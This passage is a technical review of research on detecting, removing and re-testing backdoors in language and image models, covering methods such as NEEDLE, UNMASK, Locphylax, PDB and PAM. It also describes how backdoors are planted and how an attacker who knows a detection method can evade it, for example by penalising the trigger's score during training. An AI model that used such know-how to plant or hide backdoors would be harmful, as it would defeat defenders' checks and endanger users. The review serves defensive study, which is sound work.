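NEEDLE is only useful if the defender can find the trigger first. Most methods for finding triggers run the suspect model and search for inputs that make it misbehave. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) instead compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model. The defender needs the base model that the attacker fine-tuned and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it, but doesn't have to run the suspect model.

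If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, the matrices that read this token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let Δ*W* be the difference between the suspect's matrix and the trusted one, and let *x*<sub>k</sub> be the typical input that token *k* produces at that layer in the base model. The token's score is the average of

‖Δ*W* *x*<sub>k</sub>‖

over the matrices that read the layer's input. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts each token's average score among clean models and divides by its standard deviation. The method reports the token with the highest result anywhere in the early layers, ignoring punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters.

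The method found one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating the triggers for these tests, which makes the result more convincing. However, the models had at most half a billion parameters, and all the backdoors made the model agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities.

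An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty, the method recovered neither of two triggers at any of four penalty strengths, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Freezing the first 13 layers during the attack and then filling them with random noise also hid the trigger in all eight models tested, again without weakening the attack.

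The weights that reveal the trigger aren't necessarily the ones that make the backdoor work. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate (ASR) at 97%. Khilar had more success by editing the model so that its early layers stop responding to the recovered token, which cut average ASR from 100% to 10% on six models. But deleting the token from every prompt cut it to 5% and preserved accuracy slightly better. An owner who controls every copy of the model may therefore not need to edit the weights. An edit is more useful for someone who redistributes the model, because a prompt filter protects only the systems that run it.

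NEEDLE needs a trigger that reliably activates the backdoor, and one token may not be enough. The defender would then have to guess the rest of the phrase and test it on the model. Kim and colleagues leave combining trigger recovery with repair to future work. Khilar also describes a 2026 method by Bullwinkel and colleagues that does run the suspect model and detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms.

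### Training on a trigger found in a prompt

A defender can also find the trigger when someone uses it. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this for models that start with a fully masked answer and fill in many positions at once. Backdoors in these models reportedly remain intact after BEEAR, which was designed for models that write from left to right.

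Their method, UNMASK, hides each token of a prompt in turn and measures two things. The first is how much the predicted answer changes, since a trigger should have a strong influence. The second is how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the hidden token, which they compute as

*m*/(*m* + *c*),

where *c* is the token's probability given the rest of the prompt and *m* is its probability when the whole prompt is masked. An important word in an ordinary question also changes the answer, but it usually fits its context. UNMASK multiplies the two measures and flags the prompt if any token's score exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts.

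Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven adapted methods. It also located the trigger in over 99% of triggered prompts.

The repair then uses the backdoored model as its own teacher. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives a clean prompt *x*. The copy under repair, the student, receives the same prompt with and without the trigger. Training minimises

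KL(teacher(*x*) ‖ student(*x* + trigger)) + *β* KL(teacher(*x*) ‖ student(*x*)),

summed over all positions in the answer, with *β* = 1. The first term trains the student to ignore the trigger, and the second preserves its ordinary answers. This is almost the loss used with reconstructed triggers in image models, with the teacher's probabilities in place of correct labels. The teacher is a suitable guide because the backdoor rarely affects its answers to clean prompts.

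With 512 unlabelled prompts, this self-distillation cut mean ASR from 0.95 to 0.01. The highest ASR afterwards was 0.05, for a backdoor that bypasses the model's safety training. Another model rated the quality of answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5, and the average barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56, although it fell from 3.76 to 3.38 in one group. Wang, Lin and colleagues don't report the quality of answers to triggered prompts, even though the first term directly trains for it.

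## Can removing a known backdoor also remove an unknown one?

A defender who has never seen the attacker's trigger can plant another backdoor with a known trigger. If backdoors share a mechanism inside the model, training the model to ignore the planted trigger might also disable the attacker's.

This assumes that the planted trigger and the attacker's trigger raise the same feature. In the two-feature example, the attacker's trigger works by raising the second feature, which has a weight of 5 for the target class. If the planted trigger also raises that feature, training on it with correct labels lowers the weight and weakens both triggers. The weight stays at 5 if the planted trigger raises a third feature instead.

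### A defensive backdoor

Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, planted a backdoor to counter another one, not remove it. Their method, PDB, is applied during training and requires the defender to have a clean set a tenth of the size of the possibly poisoned dataset. It stamps a 7 × 7 patch on the clean images and labels each with the next class, so class 0 becomes class 1 and class 9 becomes class 0. The patch has a pixel value of 2, which an attacker can't reproduce in a normal image because ordinary pixels lie between 0 and 1.

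The model trains on both sets, with each patched image repeated five times per pass. When using the model, the owner adds the patch to every input and shifts the predicted class back by one. The patch is meant to override the attacker's trigger. The attacker's backdoor stays in the weights and still works on any input that has the trigger but not the patch.

On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, PDB cut average ASR over seven attacks from 95.03% to 0.71%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.89% to 91.36%. The ASR is less informative than it looks, because Wei and colleagues appear to compute it after shifting the class back. If the target is class 0 and the attacker's trigger still determines the output, the model outputs 0, the shift changes this to 9, and the attack counts as a failure even though 9 may be wrong. Recovered accuracy would reveal such cases, but the main results omit it. Some better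 evidence comes from a BadNets model, in which the patch greatly reduced the activation changes caused by the attacker's trigger.

### Locphylax: capturing the unknown trigger

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) use planted backdoors to repair a finished language model. Their method, Locphylax, first teaches the model to give a neutral answer, "What can I say", whenever a prompt contains either of two known triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". It then teaches the model to answer those prompts normally.

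The first stage minimises

*L*<sub>inj</sub> + *α* *L*<sub>cluster</sub>.

*L*<sub>inj</sub> is the ordinary language-modelling loss on clean prompts and on prompts with the two triggers. *L*<sub>cluster</sub> acts on the final layer's activations. It adds up the average squared distance of each trigger's prompts from their own mean and from the other trigger's mean. Expanding the squares gives

*L*<sub>cluster</sub> = 2(*V*₁ + *V*₂ + ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖²),

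where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the two means and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the average squared distances from them. Minimising this makes each group compact and brings the two together. The factor *α* is a power of ten that gives both losses a similar size at the start. If they begin at 2 and 400, for example, *α* is 0.01.

This loss has no term for the unknown trigger, so any effect on that trigger is a side effect. In examples from three models, the attacker's trigger also produced "What can I say" after the first stage.

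The second stage trains the model on clean prompts and on prompts with the planted triggers, all paired with correct answers. If the attacker's trigger now works in the same way as the planted ones, this training should remove its effect too.

In the main tests, the model had to label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker's trigger, which was a word, a phrase or a long passage, made the model begin its answer with "Aha". The table gives the average ASR over the three triggers, in percent. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect weights with those of the clean pre-trained model and then fine-tunes the result.

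| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 60.1 | 55.3 | 89.3 |
| PDB | 39.9 | 18.1 | 39.0 |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Locphylax | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Average accuracy on clean reviews rose slightly on all three models. Fine-Mixing came closest on Qwen, but it needs clean pre-trained weights. PDB's results are hard to interpret because Wei and colleagues designed it for training on a poisoned dataset rather than for repairing a finished model.

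Adding "Aha" to a one-word answer is mild misbehaviour, but Lin and colleagues also tested backdoors that attackers had planted by poisoning human feedback or editing weights directly, and report that ASR after Locphylax was at most 8.25%. In another test, the poisoned model first refused a harmful request and then complied with it. Locphylax reduced ASR to zero on both models tested, but the test had only 26 prompts, and distillation and Fine-Mixing also reached zero on one of the models.

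### Do the backdoors share a region, or does one answer overwrite the other?

Lin and colleagues plotted the activations at the last token of each prompt in a Qwen model backdoored with the attacker's trigger "Current year: 2024". After they planted two more triggers, the prompts for all three clustered together in the final layer, away from the clean prompts. They call this "backdoor aggregation", and it is their central observation. At layer 17 of 28, the pattern was scattered and hard to interpret.

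These t-SNE plots are poor evidence about distance. Even if the triggers' activations really do cluster in the last layer, that would be unsurprising. A linear head turns the final activations into the next token, so prompts that lead to the same answer tend to have similar activations there. Any training that made the three triggers produce "What can I say" could bring their last-layer activations closer together, whether or not the triggers had anything in common before.

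Lin and colleagues accept much of this. They attribute the gathering to "answer overwriting", in which the new answer replaces the attacker's. In their view, the shared region results from the first stage, and the clustering loss makes the overwriting more complete.

Overwriting still needs an explanation, because the attacker's trigger was not in the defender's training data. The planted triggers may use a mechanism that the attacker's trigger also activates. A simpler possibility is that the model learns a broad rule, such as giving the neutral answer whenever a prompt contains an out-of-place phrase. "Current year: 2024" in a film review fits that rule. A control that adds a strange phrase nobody trained as a trigger, and checks whether the model also gives the neutral answer then, could help separate the two explanations.

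Experiments on attention heads offer stronger evidence than the plots because they intervene in the model. An attention head controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues made one head at a time spread its attention evenly and measured how much this weakened the trigger. Before they planted their own triggers, the attacker's trigger depended most on layer 18. Afterwards, it depended most on layer 4, as the planted triggers did, and disabling one head in that layer in this way cut the success of the attacker's trigger by about 94%.

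A second model, whose backdoor came from poisoned human feedback, changed similarly. The table gives the average drop in attack success rate (ASR), in percent, after disabling one head in each layer. The two layers that mattered most before planting the known backdoor are listed first.

| Layer | Before planting | After planting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.0 | 22.1 |
| 11 | 97.0 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 18.9 | 96.0 |
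| 4 | 28.4 | 92.8 |
| 6 | 22.3 | 84.7 |

The attacker's trigger seems to switch to a new route through the model. This is evidence that the known and unknown backdoors share a mechanism after the first stage but not before it, when the attacker's trigger depended on different layers. Locphylax therefore seems to create the overlap it needs to remove the unknown backdoor.

The known and unknown backdoors overlap less when the attacker's trigger looks different from the known one. Lin and colleagues tested a trigger that is a sentence structure rather than an added phrase, and its attack success rate was still 23.07% after Locphylax. The broad rule predicts this, since such a prompt contains nothing out of place.

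### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removal spreads without an overwriting stage. They gave language models eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three rare words:

- Two switch the output to French or German.
- Two make the text positive or negative in tone.
- Two produce a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
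- Two turn the text into capitals or lower case.

The researchers used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the text after it unchanged, which teaches the model to continue as if the trigger were not there. For each of the eight removals, they started again from the backdoored model and then measured the attack success rate (ASR) of all the backdoors.

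A control model received the same training without any triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, all the backdoors survived this training, so forgetting through clean training can't explain why backdoors were lost in the other runs.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others, including some with different behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also disabled the French one. Most such effects were mutual.

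The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in all six models, mostly surviving the removal of other kinds, with an average ASR near 100% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others, though removing "BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does, but their experiments don't test this directly.

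The similarity of the triggers may explain some of the transfer. All eight consisted of three rare words, so a model could learn to ignore that pattern in general. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive-tone trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They note that this pair may be a poor test, since other backdoors transferred more strongly to the French one in the main experiment.

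### Measuring how similar two removals are

Bouger and colleagues expected removal to spread when two removals change the model in similar ways. They measure this with the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). To find out how close the removal of backdoor *b*′ comes to removing *b*, they proceed as follows:

- They run the backdoored model on prompts containing *b*'s trigger and record the activations of every attention head and every MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately).
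- They do the same after removing *b*′, and compute the cosine distance between the old and new activations of each component, averaged over the prompts. The result is one number per component, *d*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*b*′).
- They repeat this for a model from which they removed *b* itself, which gives the reference values *d*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*b*).

The distance is then

CASD = Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> |*d*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*b*′) − *d*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*b*)|.

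A low CASD means both removals changed each component by about the same amount. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the removals that suppressed it ended with a CASD below 300, and ASR stayed high in the others. Across the six models, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR ranged from about 0.7 to 0.95. ASR usually stayed high until CASD fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

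The correlation doesn't show that similar changes cause the transfer. Once a removal has disabled *b*, the model continues triggered prompts normally, as the reference model does, so its activations should resemble the reference model's for that reason alone. The data also include every training step, and CASD and ASR both start high in each run and fall together in the successful ones.

CASD also does not measure the direction of a change. Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0), and one removal moves it to (0.6, 0.8) while another moves it to (0.6, −0.8). The two removals rotate the activation in opposite directions, but both cosine distances are 0.4, so this component adds nothing to CASD.

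A defender can't use CASD to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating it requires the backdoor's trigger and a model with that backdoor already removed. Researchers can use it to study transfer between known backdoors.

### Finding the components that planted backdoors change

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) plant backdoors in copies of the suspect model to learn which components to reset. Kim and colleagues compared this method, BD-VAX, with NEEDLE.

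Li and Kim first looked for the backdoor in Llama-2-7B by undoing parts of the poisoned training. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes to the attention modules, but not after they undid those to all the MLP blocks. Removing it required restoring at least 12 consecutive MLP blocks, and it still worked when they shuffled the changes between blocks. The backdoor therefore seems to exist in many redundant copies.

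This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that disabling one attention head can nearly stop a trigger. Li and Kim returned attention to its original state, in which it could still pass the trigger on, while Lin and colleagues stopped a head from selecting any tokens.

Because the backdoor is so spread out, Li and Kim look for MLP channels that many backdoors change. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, they fine-tune one copy on clean examples and the other on the same examples plus a planted backdoor. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's gives a difference Δ<sub>i</sub>. Each channel *j* then gets the score

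(average of ‖Δ<sub>i,j</sub>‖) + *λ* × (average of max(0, cos(Δ<sub>i,j</sub>, Δ<sub>l,j</sub>)) over all pairs *i*, *l*),

with *λ* = 0.01. The first part measures how strongly the planted backdoors change the channel, and the second how far they agree on the direction.

The attacker's backdoor is in both copies of each pair, so it largely cancels out of Δ<sub>i</sub>. The defender therefore needs no clean reference model. But the score also contains little direct information about the attacker's backdoor, so the method works only if that backdoor uses the same channels as the planted ones.

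The defender then resets the highest-scoring channels (3% in Llama-2-7B, 8% in Llama-2-13B) to random values and fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples. The table gives the average ASR over five attacks, in percent.

| Model and behaviour | No defence | CROW | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 28.2 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 82.0 | 51.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 52.4 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
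| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 87.7 | 68.4 | 26.5 |

Li and Kim ran CROW with ordinary learning rates. They found that plain fine-tuning at CROW's original, much higher learning rate also significantly reduced the attack success rate, so part of CROW's earlier success may have come from the learning rate.

The size of the changes matters far more than their agreement. On a refusal backdoor, scoring channels by size alone left an ASR of 10.26%, compared with 77.04% for agreement alone and 10.66% for the combined score. Agreement mainly helped preserve general ability, which averaged 59.42% with the combined score and 58.86% with size alone. These results support the idea that different backdoors use some of the same channels, but not the stronger idea that they change those channels in the same direction.

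The method also depends on planting the right kind of backdoor. Li and Kim took the channels they had found with insult backdoors and reset them in other models. This lowered ASR to 5% or less for insult backdoors with different triggers. A refusal backdoor still had an ASR of 84.26%, compared with 7.54% when the planted backdoors also caused refusals. Despite the paper's title, a defender apparently needs to know roughly what the attacker's backdoor does. A wrong guess could partly explain why BD-VAX did much worse in Kim and colleagues' tests.

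### What should a defender plant?

Bouger and colleagues propose planting backdoors in a suspect model and then removing them, to also remove any backdoor an attacker left. They didn't test this on an unknown backdoor. In the Qwen and Llama models, they planted all eight backdoors in the same training run, so those backdoors may share components that an attacker's older backdoor would lack.

Their Gaperon results are closer to the defender's situation. Gaperon's developers had deliberately included the French and German backdoors in its original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the lower-case backdoor, one of the later six, also reduced the ASR of the two older ones. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken another from an earlier stage of training, at least when their behaviours have enough in common.

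A defender facing an unknown backdoor can't ensure this, because they don't know which behaviour to match. Locphylax doesn't have to rely on existing overlap, because it first trains the model to replace the attacker's answer. It removed backdoors that added a fixed "Aha", which resemble the fixed-sentence backdoors that usually survived in Bouger and colleagues' tests. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two papers used different models, triggers and training.

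The choice of planted trigger still matters for Locphylax, as the sentence-structure test showed. A sensible defender would plant several kinds of trigger, including words, phrases and sentence structures, and pair them with different behaviours. They could also plant one more backdoor and leave it out of the repair. If that backdoor survives, the attacker's may well have survived too. Its removal would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the attacker may have used a kind of backdoor the defender didn't think to plant.

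## Is the backdoor gone when the attack success rate falls?

A low attack success rate (ASR) after a repair shows only that the attacker's original trigger has stopped working. Similar triggers may still work, and the model may retain the mechanism that made the original one work. Researchers have tested for both possibilities by searching for other triggers and by checking how quickly a repaired model relearns the backdoor.

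The two-feature example from the first section shows why the claims differ. Cutting the weight on *h*₂ from 5 to 3 stops the original trigger, but a stronger one that adds (0, 1.5) still works, with a margin of +0.5. Cutting the weight to zero would stop every trigger that acts through *h*₂. But the trigger would still activate *h*₂ in the earlier layers, so training on a few poisoned examples could quickly restore the weight. In a model that never had the backdoor, the same training would also have to create the feature.

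### Searching for other triggers

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues looked for patterns other than the original trigger that still make a repaired model predict the target class. For each image, they searched for a small change that causes this prediction and moves the features along the backdoor direction. They call these changes alternative triggers.

ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 were repaired with BAN, which fine-tunes a model under weight noise, and with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. A rate of about 10% for the original trigger means the trigger has no effect, because clean models gave about the same rate.

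| Attack | After BAN: original trigger | After BAN: alternative triggers | After NAD: original trigger | After NAD: alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Abad and colleagues also trained backdoored models on correctly labeled images containing the original trigger. This lowered that trigger's attack success rate to near chance for every attack except the input-aware one, but a new search again found alternative triggers that worked well.

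Training on the alternative triggers instead had little effect. On CIFAR-10, those triggers still succeeded on more than 95% of images in the BadNets, Blend and WaNet models. This may be due more to weak training than to a persistent backdoor. Every image has its own alternative trigger, so learning to resist one may not help the model resist another.

### Did the search find the backdoor?

Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences leave the backdoor's region of feature space intact. However, a search for small changes to an image can often fool a model that has no backdoor, and its success depends on how large the changes can be. In their main tests, the search could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, an eighth of the full range. Their appendix gives 8/255 as the default, and they don't state which limit they used after BAN and NAD. In a Tiny-ImageNet model with a BadNets backdoor,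 already trained on alternative triggers, raising the limit from 8/255 to 32/255 increased a new search's success rate from 34% to 93% of images.

An ordinary targeted attack, which pushes images toward the target class without using the backdoor direction, worked about as well as the guided search. On the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, before any repair, it succeeded on at least 93.6% of images at 32/255. Even at 8/255, it succeeded on 97% to 99% of images for three of the four backdoors, but only 22% for the input-aware one. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a change uses the backdoor. The guided search moved features further along the backdoor direction than the ordinary attack, but that was part of its objective, and the direction may not be specific to the backdoor.

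The experiment needed a control that ran the same search, with the same limit, on a clean model, but Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original triggers. Their results show that small, tailored changes can still push images into the target class after a repair, but without that control they don't show that the old backdoor is the reason.

A researcher could also run the search on one repaired model with each class in turn as the target. If the attacker's class were no easier to reach than the others, the backdoor would probably not explain the alternative triggers.

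### Adjusting the original trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, included a clean control and stayed closer to the original trigger. They first measured how much of the backdoor remains inside a repaired model, using a score they call the backdoor existence coefficient:

- In each layer, they find the neurons whose activations the trigger changes most in the backdoored model.
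- They record these neurons' activations on triggered images in the backdoored model, the repaired model and a clean model.
- They measure how similar each model's activations are to the backdoored model's, using a standard measure that compares how two models arrange the same set of images.

The coefficient is the average over all layers of

(*S*<sub>repaired</sub> − *S*<sub>clean</sub>) / (*S*<sub>backdoored</sub> − *S*<sub>clean</sub>),

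where *S* is a model's similarity to the backdoored model. The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0. If the clean model's similarity is 0.4 and the repaired model's is 0.85, for example, the coefficient is 0.45/0.6, or 0.75.

Repaired models often had a high coefficient despite an ASR near zero. The coefficient was especially high for FST, which Zhu, Liang and Wu attribute to its new head cutting the link between the backdoor features and the target class without necessarily removing those features. FT-SAM, SAU and I-BAU had lower coefficients.

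The coefficient may overstate how much of the backdoor remains. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so the two could have similar activations for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The clean model used as the zero point is trained separately and doesn't start from those weights. A fairer zero point would be the backdoored model after further training on correctly labeled inputs that contain the real trigger.

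Zhu, Liang and Wu then looked for one small change to the trigger that would make it work again on many images. They let each pixel value change by at most 0.05, or about 13/255. The attacker either knew the repaired model's weights or could only query the model and see its scores. The table gives the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last row is the clean control.

| Model | Original trigger | Adjusted trigger, weights known | Adjusted trigger, queries only |
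|---|---|---|---|
| After Neural Cleanse | 57.2 | 97.6 | 71.6 |
| After NAD | 29.0 | 97.2 | 54.0 |
| After I-BAU | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| After FT-SAM | 4.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 |
| After SAU | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| After FST | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 |
| Clean model | – | 85.0 | 57.0 |

An attacker who knew the weights succeeded on an average of 93.9% of images in repaired models and 85.0% in clean ones. An attacker who could only query the models succeeded on an average of 59.9% and 57.0%, respectively. Most of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't depend on the model ever having had a backdoor. The comparison also suggests that Abad and colleagues' search, which allowed a separate change for each image and a larger one in the main tests, would often have succeeded on a clean model.

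The gap between repaired and clean models was wider on Tiny-ImageNet. When the attacker knew the weights, the attack success rate was 71.0% for repaired models and 39.8% for clean ones. When the attacker could only query the model, the rates were 40.8% and 14.0%. These results are better evidence that part of the backdoor survives these repairs.

### Relearning from a few poisoned examples

Another test is to train the repaired model briefly on a few poisoned images. If the backdoor's features are still there, the model should relearn the attack much faster than a clean model would. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min and colleagues, who had developed FST, fine-tuned repaired CIFAR-10 models for five passes through 1,000 images. They poisoned one image for Blend, two for the clean-label attack, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. They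 kept the numbers this low because a clean model would also start to learn the BadNets backdoor from ten poisoned images.

The table shows the ASR after this training, in percent, for ResNet-18 models whose original training data was 5% poisoned. Before this additional training, every ASR was below 6%. PAM is Min and colleagues' own method.

| Model | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
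| Clean model | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| I-BAU | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| FST | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |
| PAM | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

This is much stronger evidence than the searches for new triggers, because the clean model received the same training and learned almost nothing. After four of the repairs, the models must have kept something that made the old attack easy to relearn. Training on the real trigger with correct labels removed this advantage. The same kind of training did not stop Abad and colleagues' alternative triggers, which is another reason to suspect their search partly measured ordinary weaknesses.

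Relearning is mainly a diagnostic test, because someone who can fine-tune a deployed model could plant a new backdoor with more examples. Relearning is a more realistic risk if the owner later fine-tunes the repaired model on public data that happens to contain a few images with the old trigger.

Min and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate relearning by altering the input, so that an attacker wouldn't need to change the weights. The altered inputs raised the ASR on repaired models by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean models. This difference is partly a result of the training, which penalised changes that worked on the model repaired using the real trigger, a stand-in for a clean model.

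### How far the repair moves the model

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored one, much as Wei and colleagues did for plain fine-tuning. The ASR of the model repaired with the real trigger stayed at about 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the blend. With the other repairs, the ASR was already above 20% when the blend was about equal. Min and colleagues conclude that most repairs leave the model too close to the backdoored one, so a little training can restore the backdoor.

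Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tries to move the model further. It trains on clean images and on images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. At each step, it calculates the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model,

*W* + *ρ*(*W*<sub>backdoored</sub> − *W*)/‖*W*<sub>backdoored</sub> − *W*‖,

and uses that gradient to update *W*. Here *W* stands for the current weights and *ρ* for the size of the step back. The model at this point is more likely to misclassify triggered images, so training continues after *W* itself classifies them correctly. In the two-feature example, the trigger fails once the weight of 5 drops below 4. With a step back of 1, training has to bring the weight below 3 before the model at the shifted point also resists the trigger.

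In the CIFAR-10 tests with 5% poisoning, PAM cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.1% to 2.2%, and relearning raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average ASR after relearning was 7.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%. The step back seems essential, because using BTI-DBF's triggers with FT-SAM instead left the ASR between 92% and 100% after relearning.

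A larger *ρ* gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy. For Blend, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the ASR after relearning from 33.3% to 0.3% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues suggest choosing the largest *ρ* that keeps clean accuracy, which a defender can measure, above a set limit. But in their main CIFAR-10 tests, they used different values for different attacks, and a defender doesn't know which attack was used.

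Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) got much worse results for PAM in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, which tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The ASR after relearning averaged 45.2%. For BadNets it was 58.1%, compared with the 3.9% that Min and colleagues had reported. PAM did worst on triggers that imitate reflections, on two clean-label attacks and on the adaptive Blend attack. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute the poor results to BTI-DBF, which can't reconstruct every trigger well. If so, moving further from the backdoored model helps only when the trigger is reconstructed well enough to steer training in the right direction.

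The paper's own method, BI-BAU, searches for changes to an image that imitate the backdoor but preserve the image's content, then trains the model to classify the changed images correctly. Extra loss terms push the weights that matter for these images away from their backdoored values while protecting those that matter for clean images. After relearning, the average attack success rate was 12.5%, close to the 10.0% for models repaired with the real trigger, but average clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.2%. Even in a model repaired with the real trigger, relearning brought the reflection attack's success rate back to 70.8%.

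### Relearning in language models

Language models can quickly relearn a backdoor after it is removed, but clean models can learn one quickly too. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train and share without changing the main model. Removing one direction from each part of a backdoored adapter cut the attack success rate (ASR) to zero in a model with half a billion parameters. One pass through five poisoned examples brought it back to 100%. The main model without the adapter had an ASR of zero after one pass and 100% after two. Measuring only after the second pass would have shown no difference between the repaired model and one that never had the backdoor.

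The controls also help explain what kind of distance matters. Adding random noise more than doubled the size of the backdoored adapter's weights, yet the attack success rate still reached 100% after one pass. Randomly rotating the adapter's output directions kept the size the same, and the model then learned no faster than the main model.

Removing more of the directions that the trigger uses lowered the ASR further. Over six rounds, the remaining trigger response fell from 58% to 12% of its original size, and the ASR after one pass fell from 100% to zero, though each ASR comes from only 12 test prompts. Together, the experiments suggest that a repair has to change the weights along the trigger's directions, and that large changes elsewhere don't help. This fits Min and colleagues' finding about the path between models.

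Even the most thorough of these removals left the attack success rate at 100% after the second pass, as in the main model. That is the best result one could expect from removal alone, because the repaired model is no more vulnerable than one that never had the backdoor.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports similar tests on a model that answers questions about images. After two pruning defences, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after the paper's own method, OrthoPurify. The comparison includes an unrepaired model but no clean one, so it shows which repair lasts longer but not whether any of them removed the backdoor.

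### What evaluations usually leave out

Most published evaluations test only the original trigger, and often not very thoroughly. *SoK*, a survey by Abad and colleagues, found that about 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% report clean accuracy. About 58% consider an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% report how long the defence takes to run. Most papers don't discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor.

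These omissions can hide serious failures. The survey's experiments ran 15 defences with their default settings, so careful tuning may give better results. NAD and I-BAU severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-100, more than half of the defences gave widely varying ASRs over ten repeated runs against the same BadNets attack, so a single good run is weak evidence that a defence works.

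The survey recommends testing varied datasets, models and attacks, repeating each run, giving every defence the same amount of tuning, and including clean models and informed attackers. Its guidelines don't mention recovered accuracy, alternative triggers or relearning. The experiments in this section suggest adding them, each with a control:

| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
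|---|---|---|
| The original trigger fails | ASR, recovered accuracy and clean accuracy for each class, over several runs | The model before repair, and a clean model after the same repair |
| Nearby triggers fail | ASR with small changes to the trigger, at several stated limits | A clean model at the same limits, and searches for other target classes |
| The mechanism is gone | ASR after each pass of training on a few poisoned examples | A clean model, and one repaired with the real trigger |

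The last two measures are better reported as curves. Almost any model will fail given a large enough change or enough poisoned examples, so a single number may depend more on the test's settings than on the repair.

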